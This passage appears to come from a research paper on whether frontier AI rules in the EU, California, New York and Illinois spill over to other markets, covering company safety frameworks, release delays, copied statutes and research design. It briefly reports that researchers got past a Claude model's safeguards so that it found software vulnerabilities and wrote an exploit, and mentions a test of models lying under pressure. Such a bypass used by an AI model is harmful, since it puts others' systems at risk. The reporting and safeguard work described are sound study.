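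The manipulation category has spread to a document that serves both California and the EU, but this does not show that pre-release testing for manipulation has spread too. Monitoring, unlike a test before release, can differ by place. OpenAI could watch for influence operations more closely among European accounts than among American ones, though nothing in its framework indicates that it does. Google instead sets capability thresholds for manipulation and tests models against them before their first external release, so its European commitment is harder to confine to Europe.

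### The strictest demand or a shared minimum

If single global compliance works as the theory predicts, the frameworks should converge on the union of what the regulators demand, E ∪ S. They could also converge on the minimum that satisfies each regulator.

Much of the structure that developers' compliance documents share is older than the laws, though a researcher who read only the 2026 frameworks could easily credit the laws with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the latest edition of a comparison begun in August 2024, lists twelve companies with published policies, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. METR had already observed in the first edition that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Sixteen companies had promised such policies in the Seoul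 commitments.

CSIS found that the laws are more alike in their methods than in the risks they cover. The difference in risks has narrowed in the frameworks of companies that signed the Code, because those frameworks list manipulation alongside the risks California's law covers. On this point, the frameworks resemble E ∪ S. Microsoft's rule for choosing which models to assess is another example, since a model qualifies if any one law covers it.

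The promises about each risk are often weaker in later versions. Under xAI's December 2025 document, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The June 2026 version drops both limits and no longer names the tests. It has more procedure, with a full risk assessment at least once a year, a five-part method for analysing each risk, and a security goal that covers state-backed attackers as well as criminals and insiders.

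xAI may have dropped the numbers because the tests had become outdated, and both versions allow it to change its benchmarks. But because SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to be vague. A company that publishes a number can break the law by missing it, while one that promises "appropriate" margins is harder to catch. OpenAI describes its compliance framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps more ambitious practices for the other document.

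The Code generally expects developers to use outside evaluators, but the companies' clauses on them are similarly loose. OpenAI writes that it "may" obtain their input, and Google plans to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". With such wording, a company can satisfy the EU without promising anything to people elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment, reports the same combination of fuller coverage and weak commitments. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The index credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to third-party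 audits, so the companies have not all adopted the same standard.

Grading developers against the Code may help spread European rules. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute used the Code's measures as the standard for assessing eight developers, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A company that wanted a better assessment would have a reason to write a framework similar to the Code, even if it had no European customers.

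### Borrowed wording and shared standards

Companies can also end up with similar frameworks because they start from the same template. METR (2025) offered one in August 2025, written as if by an imaginary developer. It drew mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on METR's survey of company policies, and a later revision added SB 53. METR put the text in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. A company in a place with no rules on frontier AI could publish European commitments because they were in the most convenient template.

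Some of xAI's June framework appears to have come from competitors. Its definition of harmful manipulation matches Google's from April almost word for word, and several sentences on accepting risk match sentences OpenAI published a month earlier. In one of them, xAI promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its framework has no such tiers, while OpenAI's does. The two companies could have worked from a common source instead, but either way xAI probably did not write the sentence to describe its own procedure.

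Galton's problem also arises here. A researcher who counted matching clauses across the six frameworks would overstate the number of independent cases unless they first traced where the wording came from.

Google's framework ties its decisions more directly to what other developers do. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider the safeguards on other publicly available models. If equally capable models have few safeguards, releasing Google's model adds little risk. It applies similar reasoning to security, where matching other developers' protection of comparable models can be enough.

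Suppose a law covered OpenAI but not Google, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards against biological weapons. Google's model would then add more risk than before, because people who wanted dangerous help could no longer get it from OpenAI. Under its own framework, Google would have a stronger reason to add safeguards. This would violate the no-interference assumption even if Google ignored the law, faced no pressure from customers and sold nothing in the regulated market. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Spillovers can therefore affect comparisons between companies too.

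### New commitments and old practice

A clause that applies everywhere is evidence of a spillover only if the law caused the company to adopt it. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and it supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such practices later. It supported the Code for a similar reason, saying that the Code advanced values it had long championed. Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments. These are the companies' own accounts, and the dates of their earlier policies support them, although developers have an interest in presenting a legal duty as something they were already doing.

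One way to find what a law added is to look for risks that appear in a company's compliance framework but not in its voluntary policy. For Anthropic, these are cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. But according to the same July overview, Anthropic also studies cybersecurity and election integrity outside that policy, so the law added at most these risks to Anthropic's list and may have added fewer. Google has only one framework, so a researcher would have to compare successive versions, and everything else that changed between them would affect the result.

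Some evidence suggests that compliance frameworks guide what companies do. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it tested the model for risks in areas covered by both of its frameworks before making it generally available. This links the compliance framework to actual tests, although Anthropic is again describing its own work. The card cannot show whether Anthropic would have run fewer tests without the compliance framework, because the voluntary policy already required many of them.

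The versions that regulators receive may also differ from the published ones. OpenAI's public document is only a summary for the purposes of the Code, so the AI Office may have a fuller account of how the company assesses manipulation, including any tests or monitoring it carries out only for Europe. Meta and xAI reserve the right to withhold details from what they publish. Companies have little reason to advertise that they protect Europeans better than Americans, so researchers who rely on the public frameworks will probably overestimate how uniform practice is. The error is likely to be larger for monitoring and filters than for tests of the model itself.

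## What the record of model releases shows

Anyone can check when and where a company launched a model, so release records depend less on a developer's description of its own conduct than safety frameworks do. They also show companies treating their markets differently. If a European rule keeps a model out of Europe for two months, a researcher can compare Europeans with Americans, who have access during that time.

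### Delays in the EU and the UK

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

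Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model of the day. Every model that topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by ability, reached the UK no later than the United States. EU users waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app while the model ranked first, but European developers could build applications on the model from the same day as American developers.

Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 all four companies' public releases reached the EU and the UK on time. GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies may have become more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, or that regulators may have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If clearer rules explain the change, delays could return while companies work out what the AI Act requires. The 2026 count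 excludes models released only to selected organisations, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely primary reason for each delay or non-release, though there may have been other reasons. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The published summary gives no cause for the other three. The 68 cases probably involve fewer than 68 models, because a model that was late in both places appears to count twice. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, which add up to roughly 68.

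Data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, seems to have been the main regulatory barrier. It affected images, audio and live video more than text. The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify it. A study that classified places only by the text of their laws would therefore miss this difference between the UK and the EU.

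Public explanations can be inconsistent, and they can be unreliable because a company that wants a weaker law has a reason to blame it for a delay. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described three delays linked to three EU laws: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. When Meta kept a multimodal Llama model out of the EU that year, Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* linked the decision to the AI Act's new compliance deadlines. GovAI's findings about images, audio and video make data protection law a more likely reason.

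*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, and that they were cautious about this finding. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the period they studied, and enforcement began after that period ended.

Measuring delays relative to the United States also misses delays that are the same everywhere. Suppose a developer needs three weeks to finish the report that the Code requires before a European launch, and holds back the model everywhere until the report is ready. Americans and Europeans then get the model on the same day, three weeks late, and the dataset records no delay. The absence of recorded delays in early 2026 could therefore mean that the AI Act had no effect on release dates or that it slowed releases worldwide.

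### Surveys of European companies

Small technology companies in Europe report delays much more often than GovAI's figures might suggest. The App Association, a trade group for technology start-ups, commissioned an online survey of 557 owners and senior managers at such companies in August and September 2025. In the resulting report, *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), 60 percent said they got access to AI tools later than companies in other regions. Most of these called the delays minor, while 14 percent of all respondents called them significant.

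The two figures are compatible because GovAI counted releases while the survey counted companies, and a company could report a delay if it had waited for just one tool. The survey question also covered AI tools in general, but The App Association changed this to "frontier AI models" in its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. Two lawyers from DLA Piper repeated the claim in an op-ed for the FII Institute, citing a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Their other figures also match, so they were probably citing the same survey with its American respondents included, and the op-ed is not independent confirmation.

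In the same survey, 59 percent of European software developers said that regulation had delayed their own products. The figure in the trade group's parallel American survey was 44 percent (Jones 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). With American companies as the control group, European regulation would account for 15 of the 59 percentage points. The true effect could be larger if European rules also delayed some American companies with European customers. It could also be smaller, because the surveys have no earlier period for comparison and the two groups may differ in other ways.

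This result is weak evidence about the AI Act in particular, because the duties for general-purpose models were less than six weeks old when the survey ended, and 22 percent of respondents were in the UK, which is outside the EU.

About 35 percent of the European developers said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules. The changes they listed included data handling and safety checks, and a third of them had added or expanded disclaimers. Some of these "downgrades" may therefore have been protections the rules were meant to produce.

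The trade group's president used the results to urge American lawmakers to avoid "a culture of compliance", which is a reason for caution about how the group presents the delays. But some answers in the same survey did not suit its argument. Of the respondents, 61 percent expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI by creating clarity and trust, and 59 percent thought additional rules would strengthen innovation.

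### What a delay changes

Delaying a release changes who can use a model and when, but not how the developer trained it, tested it or secured its weights. Europeans got the Claude 3 Opus web app 71 days after its American launch, and Anthropic had already trained and tested the model before that launch.

A researcher could use those 71 days to study the effects of access, for example by comparing how much European and American office workers wrote with the app. The comparison would be somewhat contaminated, because some Europeans could already use the model through applications other companies had built on it. The researcher could not use the delay to learn whether European law had made Anthropic more careful, because any extra care during training would also have benefited Americans, who got the app first.

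A developer can still change a few things during a delay, such as adjusting its filters after seeing how the first users misuse the model. Europeans may then start with a better-protected service, but the difference disappears if the developer makes the same change in the United States.

Withholding a model permanently could make more of a difference than delaying it. A developer that never plans to offer a model in the EU could skip tests that only EU law requires, although California's law might still apply. But if the developer decides to withhold the model only after finishing it, European law may already have influenced its training and testing. GovAI's 11 percent combines delays with non-releases, so it does not show how many models Europeans never received.

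### Features and watermarks since enforcement began

The cases reported since August 2026 mostly concern products and features. Google's Gemini Spark is an assistant that can use a person's browser, saved passwords and accounts for tasks such as starting a flight booking. Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans*, reports that Google extended it to more than 160 countries in July but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. It was still unavailable in those places in September, although Europeans could use other new features in the same subscriptions.

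Google gave no reason, so a researcher using GovAI's method would have trouble assigning a cause. The AI Act alone cannot explain the pattern, because the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria are outside the EU. Google may treat most of Europe as a single market when it decides where to launch. If so, EU rules could also delay a product in the UK, and a comparison between the EU and the UK would show no effect.

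Apple said it kept its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU because regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). EU officials blamed Apple in return (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). The two sides had still not agreed in October (Heute, *Apple-KI*, 2026). Their dispute is about whether rival assistants get the same access to the phone as Siri, so it provides little evidence about the effects of AI safety rules.

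A dataset of model releases would not show either case, because it would record when a model became available but not which features came with it. Regional differences can therefore grow even when new models reach every market on the same day.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with watermarks, which are patterns in generated text that software can detect but readers do not notice. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises to mark the output of models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marks may be undetectable in short or heavily rewritten text, and may appear in text that Claude only proofread.

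Watermarks should be technically easy to confine to Europe. Raschka points out in *Claude text watermarking* that Anthropic adds them while the model is generating text, without training a second model, and asks why it does not do so only for EU users. He relays an answer he received, that the Act covers Anthropic because it sells Claude in the EU and Claude's output may end up there. For example, someone in Nevada can email a generated text to Berlin, and Anthropic cannot know in advance which texts will reach the EU.

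If that is the reason, the cost of a second version (D) is high after all, because it includes working out where each text will go. Part of the worldwide practice would also be a legal duty rather than a voluntary extension. Either way, a researcher could not use new Claude models in the United States as an unwatermarked control group.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026 the United States had no federal frontier AI statute, but its government changed access to two models in every country within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version for trusted partners with fewer safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export-control order covering both. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

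Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as a demand to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could legally have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

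A researcher who used Americans as a control group for the order would have found no effect. Access to Fable 5 fell to zero both among foreigners, whom the order covered, and among Americans, whom it did not, so T equals U in the bias formula.

Anthropic restored access to some customers before others when it could identify them. Mythos 5 had few customers, and Anthropic knew who they were. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore the model to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other partners in the United States and abroad. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and returned to users worldwide on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.

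The next such order might not have the same reach. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. A developer with these controls could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, and researchers could then study the difference in access.

Unlike the European delays, the episode also changed the model's safeguards. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around them that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and also blocks more harmless coding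 requests. When Fable 5 returned, these stricter safeguards also applied to users in Paris and Nairobi, although they resulted from a dispute in Washington.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. The promise builds on almost two years of cooperation, so only part of this testing would be new.

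The US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

Fable 5 returned with its new safeguards on 1 July, a month before EU enforcement began. If Anthropic tested its models more thoroughly that autumn, a before-and-after study of the AI Act could not easily separate the Act's influence from Washington's.

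## How rules spread through norms, company disclosures and copied laws

A rule can affect places that did not adopt it even when no company applies one practice worldwide. A utility that has never trained a model may write a foreign law into its AI policy, and a legislature may copy another legislature's statute. The dates and wording of these documents sometimes show who influenced whom.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

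The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), written with UNESCO, covers the AI policies of 2,972 companies. Una Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, which is the result that best supports a Brussels effect.

Only 13 percent of the companies in the sample publicly adhere to any AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cite the AI Act. (The Foundation also gives 28.7 percent for the first figure, but 13 percent fits its other results.) That makes about 205 companies that cite the Act. About 96 of them, or 3 percent of the sample, are outside the EU.

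The 47 percent also depends on where the Foundation looked for companies. At most 676 of the 2,972 companies are in the EU, so at least 16 percent of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4 percent of the others. If the Foundation had sampled twice as many companies outside Europe, well over half of those citing the Act would probably have been non-European, even though the EU's influence would have been the same.

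The Foundation gave more places in the sample to industries where it thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, then chose the companies with the highest market value and the most employees. It aimed for about 60 percent from developed markets and 40 percent from emerging ones, and swapped in some companies that investors had nominated. Large companies are more likely than small ones to do business in Europe, so the 4 percent probably overstates the share of companies outside the EU that cite the Act.

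A language model did most of the coding, reading annual reports, privacy policies and other public documents and filling in an answer only where a document explicitly supported it. Analysts checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This method counts a company as adhering to the Act if it mentions the Act but changes nothing, and misses a company that redesigned its hiring software to comply but never wrote about it.

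Hajdari opens by saying that the citing companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later acknowledges that it binds those whose AI systems are used in the EU. About 34 of the non-EU companies (35 percent) are American, and just over half of those are in information technology. Many of them probably have European customers. A researcher should count companies with European customers as treated, and look for spillovers only among companies with no European business.

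Citing the Act is also weak evidence of a change in practice. Thomson Reuters reports from the same data that 72 percent of companies conduct no AI impact assessments and only 12.4 percent report a policy of having a human oversee their AI systems. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, but companies that choose to cite a foreign law may have cared about governance already. Without figures from before the Act, nobody can tell how much of the difference it caused.

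*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times based on the same data, argues that the Act may become the global default. But it concedes that "Influence is not the same as impact" and notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by making versions only for Europe.

For frontier AI, the larger problem is that most of these companies use AI rather than build it. The sample includes 338 materials companies, 328 utilities and 278 energy companies, and even the 355 information technology companies include makers of chips and other hardware. The parts of the Act that matter most to companies that use AI concern uses like screening job applicants, so a mining company's mention of the Act is not evidence of how developers test models for dangerous capabilities.

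### Few countries have copied the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted in 2022 that other governments would copy parts of the EU's AI rules. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA, writing in about 2025, found that few had. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and neither had finished. Peru had passed two laws that echo the EU's AI Act, and Norway was adopting the Act itself. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but requires no outside audit before launch, and its largest fine is about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

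Bologa suggests that the Act is too complicated to copy easily and makes companies pay for compliance before they can sell anything, but she thinks a scandal might change governments' minds. More recently, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared seven countries and the EU up to August 2026 and still found no single model. Japan's 2025 law, for example, relies on guidance and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies.

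The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that urges developing countries not to follow the EU, describes the Act as increasingly a global reference point. The Act could be one even for countries that don't copy it, since officials can consult a law without enacting anything like it. Bologa's count shows that Japan has no EU-style statute, which rules out one route of contamination there. But Japanese users may still get models influenced by European rules, because OpenAI and Google sell in both markets.

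### Who copied whom in the United States

The American states have copied far more closely, but mostly from one another. Some of the borrowing went in both directions.

| Date | Text | Connection to other texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Source of the threshold of 10^26 operations |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | An earlier version had thresholds like those of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 |
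| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Similar to New York's bill, and based partly on a Californian expert report |
| March 2026 | New York's governor signs the rewritten RAISE Act | Most definitions and duties match SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Draws on both laws and adds an audit |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described California's SB 53 as mirroring the measure that New York's legislature had already approved. Less than three months after California enacted SB 53, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of her state's version. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the aim was largely to match California's language.

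The wording confirms this. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a safety framework must cover. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, lists the same ten in the same order. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are also nearly identical. Smaller changes help show that the other states followed California. CSIS found that the final text of SB 53 lowered the number of deaths in the definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and that the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts later did the same.

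Illinois legislators had two models to work from, the California and New York laws. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as choosing between the few differences that remained. For example, they included whistleblower protections, as California had done and New York had not. The copying was deliberate. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* describes the Illinois law as part of a push by states for a national framework, because Congress had not passed one.

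Copying California may have made New York's law weaker. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from deploying models whose risks were too high, but the final version does not. CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other states moving towards its milder rules once it was enacted. If New York would otherwise have kept its stricter rule, SB 53 had a negative spillover on New York, and a comparison of the two states would overstate how much SB 53 had raised safety standards. However, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, so Hochul might have weakened the bill even without California's example.

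The EU's influence on the American laws is harder to judge. CSIS found four requirements in all nine frameworks it compared: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS doubts that this overlap comes from a Brussels effect and calls it "coevolution". EU negotiators took Biden's threshold as a benchmark, and the same few companies lobbied on every text.

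Some people also worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, then chaired the group that wrote the Code of Practice's measures for reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53.

CSIS's account fits the dates, though it does not rule out European influence. If Bommasani took an idea from Brussels to Sacramento, that would be both coevolution and a small de jure Brussels effect. CSIS also had a reason to play down the EU's role, because it was trying to persuade an administration hostile to European regulation that the state laws were worth building on. Because of Galton's problem, agreement among nine frameworks with shared drafters is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent ones. That agreement also concerns only what the texts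 require, which may differ from what companies do.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 11 August 2025, seven weeks before California enacted SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

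California and the two states that followed it did not agree to this. All three laws have a clause that accepts compliance with other rules only if those rules are federal.

| | Rules accepted | Duties they can satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's proposal | The EU's Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | All of the state's requirements |
| California SB 53 | Federal rules that the state designates | Incident reporting |
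| New York RAISE Act | Federal rules that the state designates | Incident reporting, with copies to the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Federal rules that the state designates | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits |

The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. In California, a developer that wants to rely on a federal rule has to notify the state, and breaking that rule then counts as breaking state law. The Illinois row comes from Morrison Foerster. The only European equivalent was in the separate Illinois bill of February 2026.

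If California had accepted OpenAI's proposal, a company that signed the Code would have had no separate duties under SB 53, so repealing the law would have had no effect on that company for a study to detect. Meta, which did not sign, would have needed a federal agreement to get the same treatment. Because California refused, SB 53 still has some requirements of its own, and researchers could look for their effects.

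The letter is good evidence that OpenAI saw a large overlap between the two regimes and wanted to satisfy both with one set of practices. But it does little to show that the EU had changed those practices, because OpenAI would have had the same reason to write the letter if the Code only described what the company already did.

European ideas can still enter Californian law in less direct ways. Each developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account the thresholds in international standards. If the department recommended the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the legislature agreed, SB 53 would cover many more models. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 of three models above SB 53's current threshold of 10^26 operations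 and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

### Promises made before the laws

Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, before any frontier statute applied to them. CSIS counts twenty signatories. They promised to publish safety frameworks, assess and reduce severe risks, and withhold a model if its risks were unacceptable. Some signatories still have no model large enough for the American laws to cover. If one of them publishes a framework today, its Seoul commitment could be the reason, without any influence from California or Brussels.

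Legislators then wrote some of these practices into law. SB 53 contains a finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and New York's legislature repeated it almost word for word. Companies also helped with the drafting. Anthropic published a set of model transparency rules in 2025 while the states were debating their bills. Anthropic describes itself in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* as the first AI laboratory to support SB 315.

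This creates a problem of reverse causation. Suppose legislators require certain practices because most developers already follow them. A researcher who compared practices after the law passed would find that the required ones were more common than the others, and could easily conclude that the law had made them common, even though part of the difference existed before the law.

However, the commitments came partly from governments. Governments organised the summit, and CSIS thinks the text probably emerged from weeks of negotiation with the companies. A researcher could therefore treat the commitments as a policy in their own right, but would face the same control group problem as with the laws, because a company that promises to withhold a dangerous model makes that promise to everyone.

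Signing the Seoul commitments also did not mean keeping them. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on compliance and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The best evidence that the promises mattered is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model only to vetted organisations, because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS considers this consistent with the promise made in Seoul. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do it, but the company might have done the same without the promise.

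The norms also spread to China, so Chinese developers may not show how a frontier company behaves without Western rules. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was among the companies that signed in Seoul, and the Future of Life Institute has graded Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud against the EU's Code. Chinese developers are otherwise an appealing comparison because their leading models are only three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones, according to mid-2026 assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues.

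But Chinese developers have rules of their own. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation, measures from August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the public to register, moderate content and carry out safety checks. Since September 2025, China has also required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. A researcher who found a hidden label on a Chinese model's output could easily wrongly attribute it to the AI Act, which has a similar requirement.

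Foreign developers can influence the content of a law as well as respond to it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. CSIS thinks New York added this provision, which it later dropped, because of DeepSeek's R1 model. Michigan's pending bill has cost thresholds that seem designed for the same purpose.

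### When deregulation spreads

Governments can weaken rules outside their borders too. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when distributing some funding. An executive order in December proposed restricting federal money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

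The effect of federal opposition on a comparison between states depends on which states it influences. If it made developers everywhere expect weaker rules, the change would be common to California and Nevada, and difference-in-differences would remove it. But a funding threat falls mainly on states that pass strict laws. If the threat led California to enforce SB 53 less firmly, a comparison with Nevada would measure the combined effect of the law and the federal reaction to it. The threat would also affect Nevada, the control, if it led legislators there to abandon a bill of their own.

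There is little direct evidence of either effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the December order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the next summer, so the threats did not stop the states most determined to act. They may have deterred others, but bills that legislators decided not to introduce do not appear in the statute book. Federal inaction encouraged legislation in Illinois, whose governor gave it as a reason for signing SB 315.

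The EU has also retreated, though not for frontier developers. It postponed high-risk duties that many other companies had expected to begin in August 2026. The companies the Foundation surveyed described their policies before that change. If companies in Tokyo or Chicago drop their preparations because of the delay, that is a deregulatory spillover. A second survey could check whether companies outside the EU cite the Act less often and cut back on practices such as impact assessments.

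Some of the states' ideas have reached Congress. CSIS found that the draft bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 had the same core requirements for frontier developers as the state laws. The bill also included a plan for licensed private auditors, an idea Virginia had taken up but not yet tried. DLA Piper explains that Virginia's law only tells officials to study whether such a system would work.

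## Which comparison groups survive

A control group has to be free of the rule's influence, and similar enough to the treated group that both would have changed alike without the rule. It also has to contain enough companies or practices to distinguish an effect from chance. These conditions are hard to meet together in frontier AI, because companies that no frontier rule reaches tend to be unlike OpenAI, and the practices most like the ones a rule covers are usually OpenAI's own. Even with a group that meets all the conditions, a researcher may measure a different effect from the one they want to know.

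### Other developers

A developer that sold nothing in the EU or the United States would be the most valuable control, because comparing it with OpenAI could show the combined effect of all the frontier rules. Most of the real candidates are in Asia, but Western norms have influenced some of them, including Naver and Z.ai. A developer that trains its model on an American model's answers may also copy some of that model's refusals, including ones that a Californian or European rule prompted.

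Chinese developers also have domestic rules to follow, and their best models are some months behind. The lag matters because the need for testing depends on what a model can do. If a model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, its developer has less reason to test for that danger, whether or not a law requires it.

In other fields, researchers often compare units just above a legal threshold with units just below it, assuming that the law is the only important difference between them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report behind SB 53, accept that thresholds are often imperfect but consider them necessary for deciding whom a policy covers. Thresholds are also imperfect for research. A developer just below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations is still far above the EU's, so the comparison could show only what the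 state laws add to the European ones. Only about eighteen models are above the EU's threshold, so few can be close to the states' threshold. Developers also choose how much computation to use, so some may stop just short of the threshold to avoid the law. Others may start to comply before they cross it.

The revenue threshold has a different weakness. In Illinois, a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns no more than $500 million a year must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it does not need a safety framework or an audit. A comparison across this threshold would therefore show the effect of the additional duties that large developers have. But Illinois counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory inside a large group is above the threshold. The companies below it would mostly be start-ups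 that investors had funded ahead of sales, and these differ from Google in much more than their legal duties.

Comparing signatories with Meta, which declined to sign the Code, can at most show the effect of signing, because the AI Act binds Meta too. Meta is also only one company, and it had reasons for refusing. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so a researcher could test whether its safety work changed more than its copyright work after it signed. This would account for company-wide changes, but xAI presumably signed the chapter it found easiest to accept.

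### Parts of the same company

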